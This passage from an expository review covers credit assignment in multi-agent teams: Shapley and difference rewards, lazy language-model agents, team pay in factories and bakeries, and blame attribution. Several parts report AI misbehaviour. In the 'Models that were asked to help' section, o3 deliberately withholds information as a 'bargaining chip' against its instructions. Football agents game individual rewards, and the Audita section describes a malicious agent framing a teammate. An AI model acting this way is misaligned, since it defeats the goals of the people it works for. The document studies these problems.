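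The third property makes Shapley credit a divided reward, and divided rewards usually have the weakness that a member can lose by doing work that would benefit the team. Suppose a review costs the reviewer 3 in computing charges and C isn't reviewing. B's review would raise the score from 6 to 10, a net gain of 1 for the team. But A would receive half of the 4 added points, so B's Shapley credit would be only 2 and B would do better by idling. B's difference reward would be 4, enough to cover the cost of the review.

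The Shapley value can also encourage too much work. If a review costs only 0.5 and C is already reviewing, B's Shapley credit of 0.67 makes a second, useless review worthwhile for B, while a difference reward of 0 does not. Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley credit prevents free riding, but that can be true only where effort has no private cost.

Difference rewards get these cases right because the term they subtract doesn't depend on what B does. Any change in B's behaviour therefore changes B's credit by exactly as much as it changes the team's score. The zeros are easy to misread, however, because each one means that the team could do without that reviewer while the other is still there. An overseer who dismissed both reviewers because of their zeros would lower the team's score by 4 points.

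Exact Shapley values also take more computation than difference rewards. For a team of five, difference rewards need the team's actual result and its result without each agent in turn, six in all. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for each of the 32 possible groups of agents, and a team of twenty has more than a million such groups.

Either way, someone has to decide what it means for an agent to be missing. Yang and colleagues would replay the record of an attempt until the absent agent's first turn, then let the remaining agents write new messages. The absent agent would contribute either nothing or whatever a fixed reference model writes in its place. This choice affects the credit. If the reference model could write a reminder module that leads to a score of 5, A's difference reward would fall from 10 to 5.

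Another approach keeps the agent in the team and varies only its action. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds on a measure of this kind that Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 2001. The measure takes the team's reward and subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which is the reward the team could expect if the agent chose again from its own policy while its teammates' actions stayed the same. If B reviews half the time and C is idle, the expected score is 8, so B gets a credit of +2 for reviewing and −2 for idling. If C is reviewing, B gets 0 either way. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, trains a central value function to estimate such baselines. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions this function must cover.

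### A language-model team in which one member stopped contributing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, an existing system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. They take turns and share the same weights, and training gives every turn equal credit for the final result. The reasoning agent increasingly left its turns blank, or just copied or summarised the planner's words. Zhang and colleagues had not expected this in a team that takes turns, because a wasted turn leaves the partner with less to build on.

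One study of a planner and a reasoning agent measured laziness by how much each turn influenced the next. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The study blocked all attention to one turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next turn changed. If they barely changed, the blocked turn had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose briefly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

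Training also brought no gain on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Two roles, untrained | 75.0% |
| Two roles, trained | 74.4% |
| Two roles, trained, with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Two roles, trained with the full remedy (Dr. MAMR) | 78.4% |
| One agent, trained | 75.5% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of only three problems, so it doesn't show that training did harm. Across all seven of the study's benchmarks, ordinary training raised the two-role team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. But a single trained agent averaged 55.1%, so adding the second role lowered performance until the remedy raised the team's average to 58.4%.

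Zhang and colleagues blame the training rule, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two attempts start with the same turns and both succeed, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn in the first counts for a half and each turn in the second for a quarter, so training pushes harder towards the shorter continuation. Early in training, attempts with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter, so they received the stronger push when they succeeded.

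Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the rule penalises short failures more than long ones, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges penalties as well as rewards, although they write that it penalises short failures less. The bias towards brevity therefore comes only from successes, and its overall strength depends on how often short attempts succeed.

Their remedy drops the division, rewards turns that influence the next one, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Tests that removed one part at a time suggest that all three help. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% with the division put back, 45.3% without the reward for influence and 50.6% without restarts. The 78.4% on MATH500 is therefore not due to correcting the division alone.

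An agent can also have a lot of influence without being useful, for example by confidently misleading its partner, so the method still needs the check on the final answer. The study is weaker evidence against copied rewards than it may seem, because part of the problem came from an averaging rule that a designer can remove while still giving every agent the full team reward.

### Estimating credit in language-model teams

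Three methods from 2026 estimate more directly how much an agent's words affected the result. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP for teams in which a planner assigns searches and calculations to workers. After a team finishes, the method hides one worker's output and has the planner answer again. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the worker's credit is the original score minus the new one. In one example, a worker looked up a historical percentage and the team correctly answered 92%. With the worker's output hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned a credit of 1.

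SHARP's credit is a difference reward, although its name refers to Shapley values. If two workers find the same fact, both get zero credit. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Every agent also receives the team's score, weighted the same as its own credit, and a small reward for using tools correctly. SHARP therefore adds individual credit to the copied reward rather than replacing it.

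Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, present CCPO, a method for assigning credit in pairs where a "Thinker" writes out its reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Solver also attempts each problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's solo result, so it is positive if the Thinker turned a wrong answer into a right one, negative if it did the reverse, and zero if it made no difference. Without the Solver there is no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the joint and solo results.

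Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result can reduce noise, and that it leaves the average direction of training unchanged as long as the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. However, they compare this with subtracting nothing. The shared-reward training in their experiments already subtracts the average of a group of attempts, so the practical advantage is probably smaller than the proof suggests.

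COSAC, a method from Deshmukh and colleagues, assigns credit without scoring additional attempts. It suits teams whose members act in a fixed order, such as a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finisher. It groups each agent's outputs by similarity of text and uses regression to estimate how much each group adds to the team's reward. The current agents then write new continuations, some starting just before an agent's turn and some just after it. The regression formula predicts a reward for each continuation, and the agent's credit is the difference between the average predictions for the two sets. This credit includes the agent's effect on those who act after it.

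The simplest form of the regression treats contributions as additive. If A, B and C tried all eight combinations of working and idling equally often, it would estimate A's work to be worth 9 points and each review 1 point. B would then earn +0.5 for reviewing and −0.5 for idling in every situation. These figures are correct on average but wrong in each situation, because the correct figures are +2 and −2 when A is working and C is idle, and 0 otherwise. Adding terms for pairs of agents reduces such errors, but the number of terms grows quickly.

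| Method | What it compares | Extra cost | Gain over a copied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | The result with and without one worker's output | Time per training batch rises from 684 to 1,345 seconds | From 47.0% to 50.8% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions |
| CCPO | The pair's result and the Solver's solo result | Solo attempts, which also need scoring | 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 |
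| COSAC | Predicted rewards after the agent's action and after a fresh choice | More text generation, but no extra scoring | Shortfall from the maximum reward, averaged over training, 17% lower on science questions and 61% lower on coding |

SHARP's gains are worth taking seriously, but they are less certain than they look. The MuSiQue test has 200 questions, so the margin of error on a single score is several points. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best system that used only a copied reward. It also reduced the trained team's text per question from about 9,100 tokens to 8,300.

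SHARP's most interesting result may be how rarely a worker changed the outcome. Even after training, hiding a worker's output turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13.0% of calls and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.4%. In more than four in five calls, it made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* treats these calls as potential waste, but some could be like B and C's reviews, where one review was necessary but either was enough.

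CCPO was ahead on MATH500 for all four models in the main comparison, and in 13 of 18 comparisons across all the test sets. These were single runs, and CCPO used more computing than the training it was compared with. With one model under a different training rule, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, while the copied reward scored 87.0%. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three trained pairs, MATH500 scores fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The Thinker added so little that even perfect credit for its work couldn't improve the team much.

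Li and colleagues also tried having the agents grade themselves and each other. In this variant, called SEPO, the grades shift the reward by less than 0.2, while a correct answer counts +1 and a wrong one −1. SEPO often did about as well as CCPO. SEPO needs no solo attempts, but it lets agents influence their own rewards, and Li and colleagues warn that such grades can be noisy or exploitable.

A single task accounted for 81% of COSAC's improvement on coding. Without that task, the shortfall was still 24% lower, but COSAC won on four tasks, tied on two and lost on four. The science-question experiment used only ten questions.

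### Help that nobody can see

All these methods need some trace of the helpful act. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a case in which the agent that benefits cannot see the help. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 once both doors are open. To earn that extra reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it. When the second agent finds the key on the ground, it can't tell whether its teammate left it there or never picked it up.

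Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including value decomposition and COMA. With every one, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. With several of the methods designed for team credit, the agents almost entirely stopped dropping the key, and with some they became worse at opening their own doors. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

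Showing each agent its own previous action helped only agents that used a plain policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens actions that precede high rewards. These agents could connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier, though their results varied a lot between runs. Malenfant and Richards then added a correction because the shared reward depends on a teammate that is still learning. A version of this correction that each agent could calculate from its own policy gave the steadiest results.

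The agents on the clinic's project could face the same problem if they shared one test server. E might release the server after using it, and D might find it free without knowing that E had released it. If credit were based only on what D saw, even a perfect formula would give E nothing for releasing the server, because no formula can reward an act missing from its record. Language-model agents can leave a message saying that the server is free, and Malenfant and Richards expect communication to make such cases easier. The agents in their experiment had small networks and learned from scratch, so the failure rate may not carry over to language-model agents.

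### When uniform credit is enough

Given these difficulties, a designer might reasonably give every agent the same signal and accept the noise. Zarov and colleagues did this with Avalon-M1, and enough training can average the noise out. In the coding experiment of Deshmukh and colleagues, uniform credit reached the same final reward as COSAC in 22 of 30 paired runs, but more slowly. Some of these ties may be weak evidence about credit, because two methods that both pass all of a task's tests get the same score.

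Team size matters as well. Deshmukh and colleagues also used artificial tasks in which they could calculate each agent's true credit. They measured regret, the reward lost by not acting in the best way from the start, and gave every method the same number of scored attempts:

| Number of agents | Regret with uniform credit | Regret with COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
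| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

Uniform credit did best with two agents, but other methods overtook it as the team grew, even though its regret rose only slightly. At every team size, it beat C3, which tests alternative actions by replaying the task and scoring the result. C3 needs fewer assumptions, but it uses so much of its budget on replays that little is left for learning.

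A badly specified credit model can also be worse than uniform credit. In a game where the reward depended entirely on how two agents' actions matched, uniform credit had a regret of 0.104. COSAC had a regret of 0.144 when it assumed additive contributions and 0.084 when it included a term for each pair of actions. Li and colleagues also found that uniform credit stayed competitive, especially where the Solver could already answer many questions alone.

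Uniform credit is sensible when the team is small, when one member dominates, or when scoring takes a lot of compute and training can run for a long time. Detailed credit should help more in large teams whose members do distinct work, if the method can represent how their contributions interact. The evidence for this comes mostly from artificial tasks with up to 16 agents, because the language-model experiments used small models in small teams.

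Moonshot avoided having to divide credit among agents by training only the orchestrator of its teams, which in this version had up to 100 sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the model, explains that the sub-agents were frozen because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a result and because training all the agents together is unstable. The orchestrator can then learn when to use the sub-agents, whose quality varies, while their policies stay fixed.

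Freezing the sub-agents doesn't make the orchestrator's reward precise. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes the feedback from sub-agents as delayed, sparse and changeable. It also describes a common failure called serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing the work one step at a time instead of sharing it out. Frozen sub-agents also learn nothing from working together, so a careless one stays careless, although the orchestrator can learn to give it easier jobs or have its results checked.

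## Shared against individual rewards: results with people and learning agents

Pooled rewards can lead to free riding and noisy credit, but they also give members a reason to help each other. Under an individual reward, for example, agent E gains nothing by fixing a bug in D's module. A team does better with pooling only if such help is worth more than the lost effort and learning, and theory alone can't settle whether it is.

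### Factory and shop workers

*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) found that productivity rose by 14% on average when the clothing company Koret switched sewing workers at one of its plants from individual to team pay. Koret had paid them a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item a worker finished. Over three years it moved them into teams of about seven, which earned a rate for finished garments and divided the money equally. A simple free-rider calculation predicts a fall in productivity instead, because a worker who sewed faster in a team received only about a seventh of what the extra work brought in.

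They explain that teams use collaborative skills that are of little use to someone sewing alone. The earliest teams gained most, and the gain shrank as more workers joined. Highly productive workers tended to join first, although many of them earned less afterwards, which suggests they valued something about teamwork besides the pay. Teams of mixed ability also did better than uniform teams with the same average ability, perhaps because weaker members learned from stronger ones.

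However, Koret changed how people worked and how they were paid at the same time. The 14% therefore measures the combined effect, and shared pay may have reduced a larger gain from working together.

A German bakery chain provided a cleaner test, because it changed only the pay. In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) randomly chose about half of the chain's 193 shops, which had seven workers on average, to receive a team bonus for three months. Sales staff in the other shops stayed on fixed wages. A shop earned €100 for reaching its monthly sales target and another €50 for each percentage point above it, up to €300, and the eligible staff divided the money according to the hours they had worked. Sales and customer numbers both rose by about 3%. Each dollar spent on the bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit, and the company later extended the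 scheme to every shop.

The bonus was small for any one worker. An average shop sold about €27,000 of goods a month, so each percentage point above the target meant about €270 in extra sales and earned the shop €50, or roughly €10 for each of five eligible workers. If workers' efforts add up, theory predicts that such a bonus will be a weak incentive rather than none, as Friebel and colleagues (2015) note in the working version of the paper. The experiment is consistent with that theory, but it contradicts some managers' prediction that free riding would make the scheme useless. Because the bonus replaced an arrangement in which selling more earned the staff nothing extra, the experiment can't show whether individual bonuses would have done better. The chain didn't measure individual sales, and Friebel and colleagues argue that individual bonuses could have discouraged useful help, such as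 preparing sandwiches for a busier shift.

They attribute much of the effect to complementarity, meaning that one worker's effort is worth more when colleagues also work hard. Their evidence comes from part-time "mini-jobbers", about 30% of the staff, who couldn't receive the bonus for tax reasons. The effect of the bonus fell quickly as the proportion of mini-jobbers rose, and it disappeared in shops where they worked a large part of the hours. If efforts merely added up, the effect would have stayed roughly the same, because fewer eligible workers would each have received a larger share of the bonus. The proportion of mini-jobbers wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the shops may have contributed.

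Larger shops responded at least as strongly as smaller ones, although each worker's share was smaller. Complementarity could explain this too, because workers in a larger shop have more chances to help each other.

### Group pay in the laboratory

Free riding is easier to see when members can't help each other. In *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997), each member of a group of six chose an effort level, and higher effort cost that member more money. The group's output was the sum of these efforts plus luck. When members simply divided the revenue, their effort fell towards the low level that free-rider theory predicts.

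Schemes that made groups compete did better than schemes that paid a group for reaching a target. Checking individuals also produced high effort, but only when checks were frequent, which made them expensive. A scheme's effect also depended on which scheme the group had used before. Competition may not work as well for AI teams, because participants could not sabotage a rival group.

Some laboratory results don't fit a model in which people care only about money. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* compares equal sharing with individual piece rates and a winner-takes-all prize, using tasks that people did separately. Less able workers were more productive under equal sharing, possibly because they felt guilty about letting their partners down. When participants could choose, they still preferred piece rates to equal sharing. The guilt explanation is hard to apply to trained agents,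 since an ordinary reward signal contains nothing that corresponds to guilt.

### Predators that divide a kill

In *Sharing is Not Needed* (2021), Zhao, Tang and colleagues used learning agents to simulate a group of predators chasing one prey, partly to examine the idea that animals hunt together because they share the meat. Each predator learned its own policy. A catch killed the prey one time in five, and only a kill earned a reward. Each predator also received a penalty in proportion to the force it used to move.

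The total reward for a kill was fixed, and predator *i* received a share proportional to

(*d<sub>i</sub>* + 1 − *k*)<sup>−*s*</sup>

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the predator's distance from the kill, *k* is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and *s* is a "selfish index". When *s* is 0, everyone gets an equal share. When *s* is 2, a predator one unit beyond the smallest distance gets a quarter as much as one at that distance. At the highest setting, 10,000, practically everything goes to the predator that made the kill, so the reward is in effect individual.

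Groups killed more prey when they divided the reward more selfishly. Selfish predators killed more as their group grew, while equal sharers did no better or got worse. Both hunted less well as movement costs rose, but even a small cost made the sharers almost stop moving, and they killed nothing once the cost factor reached 0.01. Selfish predators still hunted well at the highest cost. The abstract of the journal version, *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), repeats these conclusions.

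Holmstrom's theorem would predict much of this, because the predators divided the reward but each bore its own costs. Giving every predator the full reward would have weakened the problem.

Another test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that free riding isn't the whole explanation. The researchers took predators that had learned to hunt with individual rewards and retrained them with equal sharing. Performance fell whether or not movement was penalized. Zhao and colleagues suggest free riding as a possible cause and conclude that successful hunting isn't an equilibrium under shared rewards. But without a movement penalty, predators that share equally always receive the same reward, so none of them can gain by making the group hunt worse. The decline in that case therefore looks more like a failure of learning, perhaps because of noisy credit, and copying the reward wouldn't remove it.

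### Why a few teammates can help and many can hurt

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023), Radke, Larson and colleagues studied how team size affects learning when each member receives the average of all members' rewards. Their theory explains why pooling can help at first. For example, an agent might have to press a switch in one room before anyone can collect a reward in another. Pressing the switch earns nothing, so a lone agent has to discover that it leads to a reward later. In a team of two, if a teammate happens to collect a reward of 1 just as the agent presses the switch, the agent immediately receives a half. A larger team makes such a coincidence more likely.

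As the team grows, however, the average depends less on what any one agent does. Radke and colleagues prove that it approaches a constant, so the reward eventually carries no information about an agent's actions. Training methods that compare rewards with their usual spread can correct for the shrinking variation, but not for the noise from teammates.

In a four-room version of the switch game, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%. Larger teams gained little more, and their members pressed the switch too often and collected too rarely. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, teams of two and four did best, with half the members cleaning and half picking apples. In a team of six, three members cleaned, but two of them tended to work on the same stretch of river. Teams of two to four also did best in Neural MMO,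 a survival game in which agents need both food and water.

These experiments support the theory about team size, but they don't compare pooled with individual rewards for the same number of agents. Adding teammates to a lone agent changed both the reward and the number of agents working. In Cleanup, the reported score is an average per member, so a lower score in a larger team doesn't necessarily mean that the team collected fewer apples in total.

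### Adding individual rewards to a team's goals

A designer can also use individual rewards to get training started and the team reward to keep it directed at the team's objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulated football in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four learning players and a scripted goalkeeper faced a scripted team. Each learner received a reward of 1 whenever the team scored, but goals were rare at first. Learners could also earn individual rewards for useful passes, well-placed shots and keeping the ball, and they lost points for mistakes such as going offside.

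With individual rewards alone, the players improved quickly, but after about 15 million training steps they began to score fewer goals. They had found ways to earn individual points that didn't help the team win. Players trained only on goals learned much more slowly but reached the highest final level. Players trained on the sum of the two rewards learned quickly at first but finished at a lower level.

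Wang and colleagues' method, IRAT, gives each player two policies, one trained on individual rewards and the other on the team reward. The individual policy plays during training, and both policies learn from its games. At first, the method pulls the team policy towards the individual one so that the team policy picks up basic skills. Later, it pulls the individual policy towards the team one so that its games become more useful for scoring. IRAT reached six goals per game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million.

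The football result is better evidence about rare rewards than about cooperation, because with every method the players learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot, which was enough to beat the scripted opponents and required little passing. In one of Wang and colleagues' smaller tests, the individual reward conflicted directly with the team's task. Three agents had to reach a target smaller than themselves at the same moment, but each lost points for bumping into another. Agents trained on individual rewards learned to avoid the collisions that success required, whereas agents trained with IRAT largely overcame the conflict.

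The individual rewards in these experiments were also based on a designer's guesses about which behaviour would be useful. The clinic team's individual scores count tests passed, though agents could game those too.

### Language models that have to share what they know

Jha and colleagues tested whether training would teach language-model agents to help each other by sending messages. They used two tasks, each with teams of four. In the first, every agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if at least one agent submitted all four numbers in the right order. Agents trained with a copied reward succeeded 93% of the time. Agents rewarded only for their own correct answers succeeded 13% of the time, although they had the same messaging tools.

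The training records show how the difference arose. With the copied reward, about 80% of teams ended up with each agent announcing its number once to everyone. With individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. An agent's number helps only its teammates, and sending it uses tokens, which slightly reduces the reward for a correct answer. Each agent therefore got slightly more reward by staying silent, even though silence left all of them without an answer.

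In the second task, the agents searched separate copies of the same maze and could tell each other which branches they had explored. The team succeeded as soon as one agent found the exit. Teams succeeded in 89.6% of attempts with the copied reward and 90.6% with the individual reward, a difference of two attempts out of 192. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit alone, so reports from teammates help it earn its own reward.

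That explains why agents would read messages, but not why they would send them. Only the agent that reached the exit earned the individual reward, so telling a teammate about a dead end could help the teammate get there first. The agents' training before reinforcement learning probably mattered more. Jha and colleagues had trained the maze agents on examples in which agents announced their plans and reported dead ends. These agents already succeeded 84.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning added only about five percentage points under either reward. The number task had no such examples. The maze result may therefore show that 200 training updates with individual rewards didn't undo an existing habit of sharing, not that individual rewards would have produced one.

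Messages clearly helped in the maze, where teams with a copied reward succeeded only 70.3% of the time without them. Both experiments used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact figures could change, but the gap in the number task is too large to be due to chance in the evaluation.

### Models that were asked to help

Developers often put agents in a team without training them together and just tell them to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested how well this works with eight models from 2025. The experiment involved no training, so the payoffs appeared only in the instructions and information that the agents saw.

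Each team consisted of ten copies of one model and played for 20 rounds. Every agent had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces of information that other agents might hold. An agent earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue, but its own revenue depended only on its own tasks.

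Yadav and colleagues compared each team with a simple program that always asked for what it needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks at once. They also automated either the requests or the replies, to see whether the models failed at asking or at helping. The table shows each team's completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
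|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 did well when the system answered requests on its behalf but badly when it had to answer them itself. Its private reasoning suggests that much of this was deliberate. In 39.3% of its recorded thoughts, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such reasoning in Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

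The evidence about o3-mini is less convincing. In normal play it answered about 95% of requests, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system automatically requested every missing piece. If unwillingness to help were the only problem, more requests shouldn't have lowered its output. The extra requests may have confused the model or distracted it from its own tasks. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, although it had answered only 45% of requests in normal play.

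Agents lost nothing by helping, so none of this is free riding in the economic sense. A purely selfish agent would have been indifferent to any single request. It might still have withheld information in the hope of getting something in return later, and o3 often reasoned this way. In this game, such bargaining mostly slowed everyone down.

A small individual reward for helping made a large difference to some models. When agents earned $1,000 for each piece they truthfully shared, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 completed tasks to about 100, which was half of what the program achieved. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated well, did slightly worse with the bonus. Spelling out the best procedure raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. These models are no longer the strongest available, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment does show that telling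 agents to pursue a group goal isn't the same as training them on a group reward.

### What decides which reward works better

The table below lists the studies that compared a pooled reward with another way of paying or training the same kind of worker or agent.

| Study | Pooled reward | Team size | Alternative | Result with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | Divided | About 7 | Individual piece rates | Productivity 14% higher, after work was also reorganised |
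| Friebel and colleagues | Divided | About 7 | Fixed wages | Sales about 3% higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Divided | Varied, including 6 | Reward for the predator that kills | Fewer kills |
| Wang and colleagues, football | Copied | 4 learners | Individual rewards for useful play | Slower start, more goals by the end |
| Jha and colleagues, numbers | Copied | 4 | Reward for own correct answer | 93% success instead of 13% |
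| Jha and colleagues, maze | Copied | 4 | Reward for finding the exit oneself | No significant difference |

Studies of people and of learning agents agree most clearly that individual rewards can miss the help teammates give each other. Koret's workers and the agents with private numbers could both make their teammates more productive in ways that individual rewards didn't recognize. The studies also agree that effort falls when members divide a reward, bear their own costs and can do little for each other, as happened in Nalbantian and Schotter's groups. Zhao and colleagues' hunters fit this description less closely because they could help by blocking the prey's escape, but the cost of moving still outweighed their share of the benefit.

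Other similarities are misleading. Team rewards succeeded both at Koret and in the number task, but Koret's workers received only a fraction of what their extra effort earned, whereas each language-model agent received the full reward. The number task therefore doesn't show that AI agents would resist free riding if they divided a reward and paid for their own computing time. Large teams also cause problems in both Holmstrom's theory and Radke and colleagues' games, but for different reasons. In the theory, a member's share becomes too small to make its effort worthwhile. In the games, effort takes nothing away from a member's reward, but members struggle to learn which actions helped. Giving every member the full reward would deal with the first problem, while the second calls for better credit assignment or more training.

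How much members' work complements each other's is probably the best predictor of whether shared rewards will outperform individual ones, provided that members can recognise when their help is useful. Team size is a weaker predictor, since workers in the bakery's larger shops apparently had enough useful ways to cooperate to offset their smaller individual shares.

Whether effort is visible matters mainly because it determines which individual rewards are possible. The bakery couldn't reward individual sales because it didn't measure them, and Wang and colleagues' football players learned to exploit measurements that only approximated good play. People might also free ride less when teammates can see their effort, but the bakery results give little reason to rely on this. Its staff worked side by side, yet workers who could earn the bonus apparently failed to motivate colleagues who couldn't.

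For the clinic's booking system, individual rewards would make most sense if the five modules were nearly independent and the tests measured each one well. If B's module depends on data from A's, a copied reward gives A a reason to explain the format and B a reason to report problems with it. This recommendation combines results from quite different settings, because none of these studies varied only whether a pooled reward was divided or copied. Zhao and colleagues' hunting game would be a good setting for that test. Giving every predator the full reward while keeping the penalty for moving would show how much of the sharers' failure came from free riding.

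## Finding the defective member

Copying the reward may suit the clinic's team if its modules depend on each other, but it leaves the overseer with a single score for five agents. When the program fails, that score doesn't show who went wrong. "Who went wrong" can also mean who has a poor average record, who caused this particular failure, or who deserves the blame for it, and these aren't always the same agent.

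### Credit, cause and blame

Suppose the finished program tells patients to arrive an hour too early. The clinic's calendar stores appointments in universal time, which is an hour behind local time. B was supposed to check this and describe the format to the others, but guessed that the calendar used local time. C had no access to the calendar, so it relied on B's description and wrote reminder code that correctly matched it. D skipped the final tests it was supposed to run, but none of them covered reminders.

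Credit is an agent's average contribution. An agent caused the failure if acting differently would have prevented it, and it deserves blame if it caused the failure by breaking a duty. If the scores from the original example are also the agents' averages over many projects, the case looks like this:

| Agent | Average contribution | Caused the failure | Broke a duty | To blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
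| A | 14 | No | No | No |
| B | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 11 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| E | 4 | No | No | No |

An overseer who removed the agent with the least credit would remove E, which had nothing to do with the failure. Searching for the faulty line of code would instead lead the overseer to C, which wrote it.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this distinction into an audit system for teams of AI agents and robots. The system borrows its structure from negligence law, where a court considers whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the outcome and what harm resulted. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and the breach caused the outcome, and it flags an agent as a "conduit" if it faithfully passed on someone else's message.

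Separating blame from causation also protects agents from being framed. A malicious agent could do damage whenever a certain teammate sends it a message. The damage would not have happened without the message, so a test of causation alone would implicate the teammate. But the teammate broke no duty, and Du and Chen prove that their system never finds a rule-following agent culpable. The proof assumes that the overseer can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals the keys agents use to sign those messages.

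The simple test of causation has another weakness. If B and E each introduce a fault that crashes the login page, correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so the test finds no cause at all. Du and Chen therefore use a graded measure that Chockler and Halpern developed. It looks for a smallest set of actions *X* whose change would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding another set *W* fixed as it actually happened. Each agent with an action in *X* then has a degree of responsibility of

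1 ÷ (|*X*| + |*W*|)

For the login page, *X* contains both faults and *W* is empty, so B and E each get ½. For the early reminders, changing either B's description or C's code would have been enough, so B and C each get 1. These degrees add up to 2 because they measure how close each agent came to deciding the outcome alone, whereas Shapley credits are shares of a fixed total.

Earlier work on formal models of team decisions also treated averages and single events separately. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) studied how to distribute blame for a team's average performance. They concluded that no method is best, because the properties one might want conflict. They assign blame based on outcomes, and mention basing it on whether agents followed a set of rules as an alternative.

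Their later *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with specific events in a single run. It connects the Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a cooperating team, with structural causal models, which are sets of equations for working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It also discusses Friedenberg and Halpern's approach, in which an agent's degree of blame depends on its beliefs about what causes what. C would get less blame under this approach because it had good reason to believe B.

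### What team results can reveal

Some defects are a higher rate of errors rather than a single bad decision. Suppose the booking system works only if all five agents do their part correctly. A sound agent errs in 5% of runs and a defective one in 30%, and the errors are independent. A team of five sound agents then succeeds in 0.95<sup>5</sup> = 77% of runs, and a team with one defective member succeeds in 0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.70 = 57%.

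An overseer who knows that the normal success rate is 77% can detect the problem in about 37 runs, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real defect 80% of the time. But if the same five agents always work together, no number of runs will identify the defective member, because the success rate is 57% whether that member is A or E. The rate would also be 57% if each of the five agents erred 10.6% of the time.

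Rotating the members lets the overseer find the defective one. Suppose the overseer has a pool of ten agents, one of them defective, and picks five at random for each run. Runs with the defective agent succeed 57% of the time and runs without it 77%. At the same error rates, the overseer needs about 80 runs of each kind to detect the difference, or 160 in all. If the overseer instead scores each agent's own work, about 33 scores for the defective agent and 33 for a sound one are enough. A fixed team that includes both agents can supply both sets of scores in the same 33 runs.

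The advantage of separate scores grows with the size of the team, because more teammates add more failures of their own:

| Team size | Success, all sound | Success, one defective | Runs needed with and without the suspect | Scores needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 57% | 80 of each | 33 |
| 10 | 60% | 44% | 154 of each | 33 |
| 20 | 36% | 26% | 375 of each | 33 |

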